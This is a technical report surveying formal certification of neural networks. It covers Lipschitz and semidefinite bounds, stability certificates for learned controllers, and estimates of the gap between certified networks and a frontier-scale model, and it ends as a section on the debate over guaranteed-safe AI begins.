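The bounds for attention come from the norms of the weight matrices. Weight norms alone cannot bound dot-product attention for all inputs, so the bounds also depend on assumptions about input size. Andric assumes that whole blocks satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

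Combining the two parts gives bounds of 160,000 to 600,000 per block. An experiment in the same paper shows how loose these bounds are. Andric scaled down the output of one feed-forward layer in block 15 and compared the change there with the change at the end of the model. On the test prompts, the largest change grew about tenfold over the remaining six blocks. If those blocks all have bounds of at least 160,000, the theorem allows it to grow by a factor of more than $10^{31}$. Smaller certified constants could be used in the theorem without a new proof of the composition step.

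### What a ball of embeddings means for text

Every point in a small ball around an image is another image with slightly different colours, but text has no such small changes. Replacing a word swaps its embedding for another entry in a fixed table, and almost none of the points between the two entries correspond to a word.

A ball whose radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other embedding therefore contains no other token. A certificate for it can cover rounding noise or an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly, but not a different sentence. The balls in Ataei's tests are probably this small. For two vectors of equal length, the distance between them is at most 2% of that length only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9998. At a similarity of 0.9, which would already be high for two different words, the distance is 45% of their length.

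If the ball is large enough to include other words, the certificate must hold for a vast number of points that no text can produce, which makes the bound looser. The ball may also include words with very different meanings, since words such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the following tokens, and a ball around each token does not describe that change well.

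*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests certificates on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, comparing balls of radius 0.002 with sets built from five paraphrases of a sentence. The certificates for the balls were too loose to distinguish two attention heads, but those for the paraphrase sets could distinguish them. However, a user could check five sentences by running the model five times, so a certificate is more useful when there are too many possible changes to test.

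If each of 20 tokens has 10 permitted alternatives, there are $10^{20}$ possible texts. Ataei proves that a program can still quickly find the exact worst case for one attention head, because once the query is fixed, each other token contributes a separate term. In this example, the program needs only about 2,000 scores. This works for heads in the first block, where each vector depends on one token, but in later blocks each vector depends on many tokens, so the choices are no longer independent.

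### Are the certified radii comparable to those for images?

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz bounds in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

The newer results do not contradict this. The main difference is in what the certificates cover. A certificate for an image classifier covers the whole network and its final answer, while Ataei's covers one of GPT-2's 144 heads. Relative to the input, Ataei's radii are no smaller, at 0.1% to 2% of a token's size. A mid-grey ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a Euclidean norm of about 194, so the usual radius of 36/255 is about 0.07% of its size, compared with about 0.5% for a CIFAR-10 image.

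The largest transformer in these works with a usable bound on the whole network has 145 million parameters and a bound of 10. By the rough calculation above, that bound could certify some of the model's more confident predictions against changes of about 0.1% of an embedding's size. Newhouse and colleagues report how many tokens the model predicted correctly, but not how many of those predictions a certificate would cover. TinyLlama is about eight times as large, but its formally certified bounds cover only five feed-forward layers.

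## What has been certified in feedback control, and can a small certificate cover a large learned part?

Control engineers often have to prove that a machine is stable without knowing exactly how one of its parts behaves, such as an actuator whose response varies or a sensor whose signal arrives late. They find an inequality that the part's input and output always satisfy, then prove stability for every part that satisfies it. That part can be a neural network. If the proof needs only one inequality about the whole network, the size of the certificate does not depend on the number of parameters.

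### Integral quadratic constraints

The quadratic constraints on activation functions hold at every instant. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) applies to a whole signal and only has to hold for a sum over time. Let $p(k)$ and $q(k)$ be a component's input and output at time step $k$. A simple IQC is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}\big(L^2p(k)^2 - q(k)^2\big) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } N.$$

It limits the component's gain to $L$, with signals measured over time.

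A one-step delay, $q(k) = p(k-1)$, shows why the sum matters. If the input is 1 at one step and 0 at the next, the output at the second step is 1, so no finite $L$ makes the inequality hold at that step alone. But if the delay starts at rest, the sum for $L = 1$ equals $p(N)^2$, which is never negative.

More detailed IQCs relate values of $p$ and $q$ at different times by first passing both signals through a filter, a small linear system with memory. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses IQCs to describe time delays, actuator limits and dynamics missing from the model.

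A stability proof combines such constraints with a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from rest that must shrink at every step. Take a plant (the machine or process under control) with a single state $x$ and a component that receives $x$ and returns $w$:

$$x(k+1) = \tfrac12x(k) + \tfrac14w(k).$$

Suppose the only known fact about the component is that $|w| \le L|x|$. For any $x$ and $w$,

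$$x^2 - \big(\tfrac12x+\tfrac14w\big)^2 = \big(\tfrac12x-\tfrac14w\big)^2 + \tfrac18\big(4x^2-w^2\big).$$

The left-hand side is the amount by which $x^2$ falls in one step. The right-hand side is at least $(4-L^2)x^2/8$, so the state converges to zero if $L < 2$. For $L = 1.6$, $x^2$ falls by at least 18% at every step.

The number $\tfrac18$ is the multiplier. With several states, $x^2$ becomes $x^\top Px$, and a semidefinite program searches for the matrix $P$ and the multipliers together.

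### Certified neural controllers

Yin and colleagues certified two controllers that they had trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Each controller had two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. One balanced an inverted pendulum, a system with two state variables, and the other kept a car in its lane, a system with four.

Yin and colleagues' certificates use a constraint for every neuron instead of one gain for the whole network. The usual constraint, with slopes between 0 and 1, is too weak for an upright pendulum because it allows every neuron to return zero, which would switch the controller off and let the pendulum fall. They therefore restricted the first layer's inputs to a small interval and used bound propagation to find intervals for the second layer. For the pendulum, the first-layer interval ran from $-0.1$ to 0.1, where $\tanh(v)/v$ lies between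 0.997 and 1, so each neuron in that layer is almost linear.

The proof must also show that the inputs stay in these intervals. A second set of matrix inequalities places the ellipsoid $x^\top Px \le 1$ inside the region where the constraints hold. Since $x^\top Px$ keeps falling, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it. Wider intervals allow a larger ellipsoid but weaken the constraints, so the designer has to try several widths.

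The pendulum's certified ellipsoid lies within 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, of upright. The car travels at 28 metres per second, and its certificate allows for a steering limit of 30 degrees and an unknown linear actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1. The certificate covers a straight road, although the training roads had curves with radii down to 200 metres.

For the car, Yin and colleagues also tried an IQC that relates each neuron's activation at one time step to its activation at the next. This raised the determinant of $P^{-1}$ from $3.2\times10^5$ to $1.1\times10^6$, which made the ellipsoid's volume about 1.9 times as large. The constraint requires one additional state per neuron, so $P$ gained 64 rows. The paper gives no solving times.

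Later certificates cover only slightly larger controllers. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) puts the limit of one leading method at several hundred neurons. That method describes the controller with polynomial equations and inequalities, which are exact for ReLU but only approximate for functions such as tanh.

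Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) argue in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* that control needs proofs over a large region of states, where bound propagation is much weaker than on a small ball around an image. As a test, they trained a classifier to separate points on two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained it so that a semidefinite bound proved that it classified every point of the inner sphere correctly.

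With 10 inputs, the final semidefinite check took 2.4 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, which adds case splitting to α-CROWN, took about two hours. Their largest network had 40 inputs, 240 hidden neurons and 20,000 parameters. Its check took 163 seconds, and its accuracy over both spheres was 91.8%. For wide random networks on a ball of fixed radius, they proved that linear bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, while the semidefinite bound does not grow.

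### Recurrent networks that satisfy the constraints by design

A controller with memory needs a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a family of these networks (RENs) that satisfy chosen IQCs for every setting of the trainable parameters. At each step a REN with state $x_t$ and input $u_t$ computes

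$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bw_t + Eu_t + r, \qquad w_t = \sigma(Cx_t + Dw_t + Fu_t + s).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, the capital letters are weight matrices, and $r$ and $s$ are biases. The neuron outputs $w_t$ appear on both sides of the second equation, so a program has to solve for them. This form lets a single REN represent any ordinary deep network.

Every REN is contracting, meaning that two copies given the same inputs but different starting states converge exponentially fast. The designer can also fix an upper bound on the gain from input to output. Revay and colleagues trained RENs with 75 states, 150 neurons and about 118,000 parameters to predict vibrations measured on an F-16 aircraft. The table shows results for a version in which the neurons form no loops. The observed gain is the largest a search found, so the true gain lies between it and the guaranteed bound.

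| Guaranteed gain | Observed gain | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| no bound | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The smaller bounds are nearly tight, but a bound of 10 almost doubles the prediction error.

Solving for $w_t$ is slow on graphics processors. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, removed that step by placing an ordinary deep network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 inside a linear system. The formulas for the linear system ensure that the whole network is contracting. With one state, let

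$$x_{t+1} = ax_t + bw_t, \qquad w_t = \varphi(cx_t),$$

where $\varphi$ is the deep network. Training can choose any 2-by-2 matrix $X$ and any numbers $c$ and $\beta$. The program then forms

$$H = X^\top X + \begin{bmatrix} c^2 & 0 \\ 0 & \beta^2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad e = \tfrac12(H_{11}+H_{22}), \qquad a = \frac{H_{21}}{e}, \qquad b = \frac{\beta}{e},$$

leaving out a small constant that keeps the stability condition strict. If $X^\top X$ has 1 on its diagonal and $\tfrac12$ elsewhere, and $c = \beta = 1$, then $e = 2$, $a = \tfrac14$ and $b = \tfrac12$. The difference between two states shrinks to at most $\tfrac14+\tfrac12 = \tfrac34$ of its size at each step, whatever $\varphi$ computes.

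On five tasks, these networks ran 14.5 to 45.7 times as fast as RENs with similar numbers of parameters. They were slightly less accurate on two tasks and better on one. The largest image classifiers had about 130,000 parameters. The construction would also work with a transformer whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, but Barbara and colleagues tested only fully connected networks. The size of the linear system is also limited, because $X$ has $4n^2$ entries for $n$ states, so a thousand states would require 4 million parameters for $X$ alone. Barbara and colleagues suggest a low-rank version that would need far fewer.

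### A large component as a block with a known gain

The stability proof for this design depends on the deep network only through its gain. A similar proof can treat any large learned component as a block with gain at most $L$. If the gain of everything around it is at most $g$, the small-gain condition $gL < 1$ is enough for stability.

If the rest of the loop has a gain of 0.5, the component's gain must be below 2. The one-state plant above has this gain, since holding $w$ at 1 drives $x$ to 0.5. The certificate for that loop used a matrix with two rows, and it would still have two rows if the component had a trillion parameters. The component's size matters only for proving that its gain is below 2.

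The guarantee weakens as the gain approaches the limit. A disturbance that enters the loop can grow to as much as $1/(1-gL)$ times its original size. For $g = 0.5$, that factor is 5 when $L = 1.6$ and 20 when $L = 1.9$.

A weaker limit on the gain would not guarantee stability in this example, because a component that returns $w = 2x$ keeps the state constant forever. But the gain does not measure the direction of the response. A component that returns $w = -5x$ has a gain of 5, yet the state shrinks to three quarters of its size at every step. The loop is stable whenever $w$ lies strictly between $-6x$ and $2x$ for every non-zero $x$. A proof that uses only the gain covers only the part of that range between $-2x$ and $2x$.

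The loss is more serious when the plant is unstable without its controller. A limit on gain alone permits a network that always outputs zero, so a small-gain proof cannot certify a network that keeps an inverted pendulum upright. One remedy is to let a simple linear controller balance the pendulum and add the network's command to that controller's output. The system around the network is then stable and has finite gain.

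*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* proposes a compromise between the small-gain condition and a full semidefinite program. It splits the full matrix inequality exactly into one inequality for the plant and another for the network, linked by shared unknown matrices. A fast Lipschitz method such as ECLipsE-Fast then computes the multipliers for all but the last layer. With these fixed, a small program computes the rest, so the result is valid but can be looser than the full program's.

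The sizes below are for a network with 50 layers of 100 neurons each, connected to a plant whose states and outside signals total 10.

| Condition | Rows in the main inequality | Information about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 5,010 | every layer |
| Reduced condition | 210 | last layer, plus a summary of the others |
| Small gain | 110 | one number |

The matrix in the reduced condition grows with the width of the last two layers, but not with depth. If each of those layers had 10,000 neurons, the matrix would have more than 20,000 rows.

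If these conditions hold, any two trajectories approach each other when no outside disturbance acts. This guarantee suits networks with biases, which can shift the point where the system comes to rest. But trajectories that approach each other need not settle at a point, and the paper gives a counterexample.

### Proving or enforcing the gain

The small certificate still requires someone to establish the learned component's gain, which is the Lipschitz problem again. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) describes scaling semidefinite bounds to deep, state-of-the-art networks as an open research problem.

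Enforcing the gain by design is easier. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic, so it would comfortably satisfy the condition in this loop if someone bounded its rounding errors. A transformer with a proven bound of 10 would need the rest of its loop to have a gain below 0.1.

A designer could also lower the bound by multiplying the network's output by a small constant. A constant of 0.15 turns a bound of 10 into 1.5, but also shrinks every command to 15% of its size. If the proven bound is $10^{264}$, the constant would have to be so small that the network would have almost no influence.

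A bound that holds only for some inputs can be enough. In the one-state example, suppose the component's gain is below 2 for inputs between $-1$ and 1. A state that starts in this range stays in it, so the bound keeps applying. Yin and colleagues use the same argument for their ellipsoids, and it allows local Lipschitz bounds to be used.

Another option is to reduce the surrounding gain. Revay and colleagues did this for a linear plant by running a model of the plant alongside it and giving the network only the difference between the measured output and the model's prediction. The network's commands enter both the plant and the model, so their effects cancel in that difference. The surrounding gain is therefore zero, because none of the network's output returns to its input. The system then stays stable with any contracting network, however large the network's gain.

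They tested this with a randomly generated REN of 50 states and 500 neurons, and optimised only its output weights. The controller learned to respond strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones, which kept its commands within the limit they set. A linear controller, which has to respond in proportion to the disturbance, did not drive the output to zero.

The cancellation depends on an accurate model. If modelling errors let 1% of the network's command return to its input, the surrounding gain is 0.01 and the network's gain must be below 100.

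### Limiting the commands at run time

If nobody can prove a useful gain, a designer can limit the network's commands while the system runs. A small program, often called a safety filter, predicts the next state from a model of the plant. If that state lies in a certified region, the filter passes on the network's command. Otherwise, it substitutes the command of a small certified fallback controller.

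Take the unstable plant

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad |u(k)| \le 1.$$

The fallback $u = -x/4$ gives $x(k+1) = 0.95\,x(k)$, and its commands stay within the limit when $|x| \le 4$. The filter therefore accepts the network's command only if the next state lies between $-4$ and 4. At $x = 3$, a command of 0.5 would make the next state 4.1, so the filter sends $-0.75$ instead and the state becomes 2.85. A state that starts in this region never leaves it, whatever the network computes.

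With several states, the region can be an ellipsoid $x^\top Px \le 1$. A semidefinite program finds this ellipsoid in advance for the fallback alone. For four states, $P$ has 10 distinct entries. The filter evaluates one short formula at each step, regardless of the network's size.

The proof depends on a correct plant model. If the state in the example really grows by a factor of 1.3 per step, a full command at $x = 4$ still leads to 4.2, and the state escapes. The filter can handle errors with a known limit. If outside disturbances can move the state by up to 0.1 per step, the filter can require the predicted state to stay within 3.9, which the fallback can always achieve.

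The fallback must also be able to recover from every state the filter allows. In the example, no permitted command can stop the growth once $|x|$ exceeds 5. The pendulum of Yin and colleagues has the same kind of limit, although they did not test a safety filter on it. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 0.74 newton metres on the pendulum, while the motor can supply only 0.7. If the pendulum comes to rest more than about 72 degrees from upright, no controller can lift it back. At 42 degrees, the edge of the certificate's range, the motor has about 0.21 newton metres to spare. One wrong command at full torque can change the pendulum's speed by up to 0.37 radians per second in one 0.02-second step, so the filter must act before the state reaches the edge.

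Finally, a short list of measurable numbers must describe the state. With 1,000 state variables, $P$ would have about 500,000 distinct entries. The designer must also express safety as a region of those states. This is possible for a pendulum or a car, but no comparable plant model exists for the people who read a language model's answers.

A filter also cannot make the network useful. In the one-state example, the network could hold the state close to 4 indefinitely without breaking any of the filter's rules. We could prove that the state returns to zero only if the filter also required progress, for example by accepting only commands that reduce $x^2$.

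### Many certified parts connected together

When several certified parts influence one another, their individual certificates are not enough to certify the whole system. Suppose each of three parts passes on at most 0.4 of the signal it receives from each of the other two. One version of the small-gain condition places these gains in a matrix, with zeros on the diagonal, and requires its largest eigenvalue to be below 1. Here it is 0.8, so the condition holds. Adding a fourth part of the same kind raises the eigenvalue to 1.2 and the proof fails, even though the original three parts have not changed.

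A single semidefinite program for the whole system could take into account more detail about the connections between subsystems, but it soon becomes too large. *From Data to Sliding Mode Control of Uncertain Large-Scale Networks* (2025) calculates that, for one method of designing controllers from data, the memory needed grows with the fourth power of the number of subsystems, so ten times as many subsystems would take 10,000 times the memory. The paper therefore certifies the subsystems separately and combines the results.

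A large system is easier to certify when its parts repeat, because one proof can cover several of them. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) studies systems such as a line of vehicles in which disturbances must not grow from one vehicle to the next. Growth of only 2% per vehicle would make a disturbance about 2.7 times as large after 50 vehicles. The paper's certificates are trained neural networks instead of solutions to matrix inequalities, but the same saving is available when vehicles have equivalent roles. The method took an average of 1,108 seconds for a platoon of 50, while full retraining and verification did not finish within four hours. When a new group of vehicles joined a system that already had controllers, reusing those controllers cut verification from 236 to 61 seconds.

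## How wide is the gap to frontier size, and do the trends close it?

The certified networks described so far range from a controller with 64 neurons to an image classifier with two billion parameters. Comparing them with a frontier model requires its width and depth, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their leading models. The best available comparison is with an open-weight model, one whose developer releases the weights.

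The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight release up to then, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts its benchmark results close to those of the frontier models of the time. Mistral Large 4 is smaller, with 1.05 trillion parameters according to Mistral (2026), which does not list its width or depth.

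### Activations for one token and for a long text

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One token therefore uses only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 92 of the 93 layers are of this kind. Each has 896 experts, of which the router picks 16, and two shared experts that process every token. An expert has 3,072 hidden neurons. If the shared experts are equally wide, one token produces

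$$92 \times (16 + 2) \times 3{,}072 \approx 5.09 \text{ million}$$

activations in these layers. The model accepts texts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, which produce about 5.3 trillion.

A certificate that holds for every input would have to cover all the experts, since any of them might be chosen. That raises the count for one token to about 254 million.

These counts leave out attention. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 69 layers carry information from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. The other 24 layers let each token attend to all earlier ones. With 96 heads per layer, those 24 layers have about 1.3 quadrillion attention weights for a full-length text, some 240 times the number of feed-forward activations. Ataei's program for a single attention head treats each attention weight as a variable.

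The number of activations also depends on a model's design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, has more than half as many parameters as K3 but only about 1.3 million feed-forward activations per token, because it uses 7 experts per layer and K3 uses 18.

### Differences that a count does not show

K3's router is one of the features that would make the published methods fail at any size. Suppose a router sends negative $x$ to an expert that returns 0 and positive $x$ to an expert that returns 1. The output jumps at $x = 0$, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. In K3, a tiny change in the input can swap the experts ranked 16th and 17th and cause a similar jump, unless the model gives experts at the cut-off a weight of zero. A local certificate would have to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the selection in any of the 92 layers, or cover both sides of the jump.

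K3's "attention residuals" let a layer take the outputs of much earlier layers as input. These connections fill in many of the zero blocks of the LipSDP matrix, so the exact split into pairs of layers no longer applies.

K3 also runs in very low precision, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. A certificate can use the rounded values of the weights. But the model rounds its activations as it runs, which can change a number by about 6% even in the more precise of the two common 8-bit formats. The transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained with a Lipschitz bound of 10 tolerates changes of only about 0.1% of an embedding's size.

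### The largest certified systems

The table lists the largest system for each main approach. The last two columns show how many times larger K3 is, by parameters (K3 has 2.8 trillion) and by activations for one token (K3 has 5.09 million).

| Approach | Work | Certified property | Parameters | Activations | Gap, parameters | Gap, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Dathathri and colleagues, 2020 | same class if each pixel changes by up to 2/255 | 2 million | 20,000 | 1.4 million | 250 |
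| Bound propagation with a semidefinite correction | Chiu and colleagues, 2025 | same class within Euclidean radius 8/255 | 2.47 million | 65,000 | 1.1 million | 78 |
| Layer-by-layer program | *ECLipsE*, 2024 | global Lipschitz bound | 2 million | 10,000 | 1.4 million | 510 |
| Layer-by-layer formula | *ECLipsE*, 2024 | global Lipschitz bound | 49 million | 50,000 | 57,000 | 100 |
| By design, SLL | Araujo and colleagues, 2023 | same class within Euclidean radius 36/255 | 1.1 billion | – | 2,500 | – |
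| By design, LipNeXt | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | same class within Euclidean radius 36/255 | 2.1 billion | 185,000 per image position | 1,300 | see below |
| Transformer with capped weights | Newhouse and colleagues, 2025 | Lipschitz bound of 10 | 145 million | – | 19,000 | – |
| Controller, after training | Yin and colleagues, 2020 | stability in a region | 1,200 | 64 | 2.3 billion | 79,000 |
| Controller, by design | Revay and colleagues, 2021 | stability with a linear plant | – | 500 | – | 10,000 |

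The two *ECLipsE* networks had random weights, and the figures for SLL come from a program with a known error.

LipNeXt may already have as many activations as a frontier model. With 5,792 channels and 32 blocks, it computes about 185,000 activations at each position of the image grid. Hu and colleagues do not give the grid's size for ImageNet, but even a 7-by-7 grid would produce about 9 million activations, more than K3's feed-forward layers produce for one token. LipNeXt does not need a solver, so the number of activations has little effect on how much compute its certificate takes.

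The gaps in the table assume that each system processes a single token, but language models rarely process only one. Ataei's longest timed example had 13 tokens, and K3's full context length is about 80,000 times that.

### How long hardware growth alone would take

In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. If the work of finding a certificate grows as $n^k$, where $n$ is the number of activations, the largest $n$ these machines can handle in a fixed time grows by a factor of $2.5^{1/k}$ a year. That factor is 1.17 for an interior-point solver that ignores the problem's structure ($k = 6$), 1.36 for a solver that uses it ($k = 3$), and 2.5 for a first-order search whose number of steps does not grow with the network ($k = 1$).

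To make $n$ larger by a factor of $R$ then takes

$$t = \frac{k \ln R}{\ln 2.5} \text{ years.}$$

The table starts from the 65,000 activations of 2025.

| Target | Activations | Years at $n^6$ | Years at $n^3$ | Years at $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, selected experts | 5.1 million | 29 | 14 | 5 |
| One token, all experts | 254 million | 54 | 27 | 9 |
| 1,000 tokens, selected experts | 5.1 billion | 74 | 37 | 12 |
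| Full length, selected experts | 5.3 trillion | 119 | 60 | 20 |
| Full length, attention weights only | 1.3 quadrillion | 155 | 78 | 26 |

Starting from 65,000 activations makes the slower methods look better than they are, because no full semidefinite program has reached that size. If we start from the 20,000 activations of 2020 instead, the times in the first row become 36, 18 and 6 years.

The longer periods are hardly forecasts, because nobody can promise that hardware will keep improving at this rate for three decades. Even the first row requires 230 billion times today's computation at $n^6$, and about 480,000 times at $n^3$.

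Frontier models are growing too. K3's predecessor, released a year earlier, had one trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them per token (*Kimi K2*, 2025). K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters and uses 3.25 times as many per token. The Kimi series is a reasonable guide to the largest open models, since it included the largest one in nine of the twelve months before K3 was announced, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

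If activations grow in line with active parameters, even the linear method can't keep up with growth by a factor of 3.25 a year. Measured over a longer period, growth was slower. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters per token, so active parameters doubled each year between R1 and K3. At that rate, the linear method would take about 19 years instead of 5 to catch up with a single token of the newest model, and the cubic method would fall further behind every year.

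### What a training budget could pay for

Chiu and colleagues set the 2025 record on a single graphics processor, but the projection assumes that they used all the hardware available at the time. A developer who spends millions of dollars training a frontier model could spend far more than the cost of one processor on certifying it.

For scale, training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The following estimates count all operations as equal, but a certificate needs more precise arithmetic than training does, so they understate the compute it needs relative to training.

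An interior-point solver that ignores structure needs about $n^6/24$ operations per step. All the compute used to train K2 would be enough for one such step on a network with about 20,000 activations. No plausible growth in hardware will make this method workable at frontier size.

If compute grows cubically, certifying a single token of K3 is feasible. Factorising a matrix with 5.09 million rows takes about $4.4\times10^{19}$ operations, a tiny fraction of the budget. The matrix would fill about 207 terabytes, the combined memory of about 2,600 H100 processors. A full search needs many such factorisations, but large clusters could do them.

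The first-order method of Dathathri and colleagues would take even less computation. If it ran for 60,000 steps with 200 Lanczos iterations each, and each iteration took twice the computation of a training pass, the search would take about $1.5\times10^{19}$ operations for one token of K3 and about $1.6\times10^{25}$ for a full-length text. The full-length figure is five times K2's training budget, without counting attention. Each of these searches would certify one text against small perturbations, so the next text would need a new search.

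The final check is a separate problem because it stores the whole matrix, which for a full-length text would take up about $2\times10^{26}$ bytes, more than any computer can hold. It also needs high precision, because an error in the smallest eigenvalue loosens the bound in proportion to $n$. To keep this loss below 0.1, the eigenvalue must be accurate to about $4\times10^{-8}$ for one token and $4\times10^{-14}$ for a full-length text. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about $10^{-16}$, but rounding errors build up in calculations of this length.

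### Closed-form bounds at frontier width

The formula-based methods need much less computation. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on a laptop for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. Its computation per layer grows with the cube of the width, so an ordinary network with K3's 93 layers and width of 7,168 would take about three hours on the same machine. The version that solves a small semidefinite program for each layer took 23 minutes for 50 layers of 200 neurons, which suggests it would need more than a century for the K3-sized network.

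The three-hour estimate is for a plain network with about 4.8 billion parameters. In K3, the 18 experts that process a token have a total of 55,296 hidden neurons per layer. A direct calculation with matrices of that size would take roughly two months on the laptop, or much less on a cluster.

The result would probably be of little use. The ECLipsE-Fast bound was already 91% of the norm product at a width of 1,000, so at 7,168 the formula would probably improve on the norm product by less than 10%. If each of 93 layers had a norm of 2, the norm product would be about $10^{28}$, and a bound 10% smaller would still be too large to certify anything. The formula also does not apply to K3's layers, because their activation function multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input and so does not satisfy the slope condition.

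### Records have grown more slowly than hardware

Between 2020 and 2025, the largest network with a semidefinite certificate found after training grew from 20,000 to 65,000 activations, about 27% a year. Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year increases 98-fold over five years. At that rate, the record would have reached about two million activations if computation were the only limit and the amount needed grew linearly with the number of activations.

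The newer record even used less computation. Chiu and colleagues needed 73 seconds per image on a somewhat faster processor, whereas a single verification problem took up to three hours in 2020. Most of the reduction came from a simpler relaxation.

Full semidefinite programs did not advance by this measure. Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the best solvers on modern hardware were too slow for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. In their own tests of LipSDP, the whole program took too long on CNN-A, a CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 activations. Splitting the network into two-layer pieces cut the time to 1.7 hours, but the result certified 39% of the images, the same share that the norm product certified in 0.2 seconds. On CNN-B, which has 20,000 activations, the split version was also too slow.

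SDP-CROWN's running time, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to network size. It took 12 seconds per image on CNN-A, 16 on CNN-B and 73 on ConvLarge. If that trend continued, a network with 5.09 million activations would take about an hour and a half per image on the same processor. Three networks of different shapes are weak evidence for this extrapolation, and bound propagation usually computes separate limits for each hidden neuron, which suggests growth closer to $n^2$. Even at that rate, an image would take about five days, so a lack of computing power does not explain why the record is still 65,000 activations.

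Networks certified by design have also used far less hardware than is available. Hu and colleagues trained their largest LipNeXt on 16 H100 processors. One pass through ImageNet took the equivalent of 8.9 minutes on eight processors for the model with one billion parameters and 17.8 minutes for the one with two billion. If the time stayed proportional to size, a LipNeXt as large as K3 would take about 16 days per pass on eight processors or, if the work divided evenly, 24 minutes on 8,000. Earlier designs were less suited to such hardware. LiResNet's numbers sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic, and BRONet depends on complex numbers, which take more memory.

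The benefit of the extra size is less clear. Going from two billion parameters to 2.8 trillion takes about ten doublings. The last doubling on ImageNet added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling added the same, a network of K3's size would certify about 51% of the images at the smaller radius and 36% at the larger. ImageNet has too few images to train such a network, and without more data certified accuracy could fall, as it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

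### Looseness as the limit

The 2020 and 2025 records do not form a trend, because the newer one covers a much smaller set of perturbations and a network trained to be easier to certify. These differences can increase the number of activations handled even if the method has not improved.

A better comparison stays within one set of tests and uses the share of attack-surviving images that the method could certify. A share of 100% would mean that the bounds were tight enough to certify every one of those images.

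| CIFAR-10 tests | CNN-A (10,000) | CNN-B (20,000) | ConvLarge (65,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first pair of networks | 75% | 51% | – |
| 2020, second pair | 86% | 74% | – |
| 2025, retrained | 88% | 83% | 88% |

The second pair from 2020 has the same two architectures but different training. In both pairs the share fell when the number of activations doubled. If it kept falling by the same factor with each of the eight doublings from CNN-B to one token of K3, the first pair would end at about 3% and the second at about 23%. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because the two differ so much and because the training methods also differed between CNN-A and CNN-B. But both suggest that the bounds would fail on most inputs long before the computation became impossible.

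The 2025 results look better, since the share stayed above 80%, but ConvLarge was tested at only a third of the radius used for the other two networks. A smaller radius makes the bounds tighter, so the tests cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of radius. They do suggest that training for a small Lipschitz constant slows the loss of tightness.

More computing power could make it feasible to use a tighter relaxation or split the problem into cases, but it would not tighten a given relaxation. If each additional split neuron doubles the work, a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power allows only about 1.3 more split neurons a year.

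## Why do some expect certificates to stay small and others expect them to scale?

The public debate over proofs for advanced AI is mostly about formal verification in general, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Semidefinite certificates are one tool for this, so much of the debate applies to them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that safety-critical AI systems should carry a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already argued that proof is the only way to guarantee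 control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It called for hardware that runs code only if the code comes with a proof of safety.

The main published criticisms are an essay by Dickson (2024), *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

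### The case that certificates will stay small

Different authors supply different parts of the sceptical case. Applied to semidefinite certificates, it runs as follows:

1. As networks grow, proofs need much more computation and their bounds get looser.
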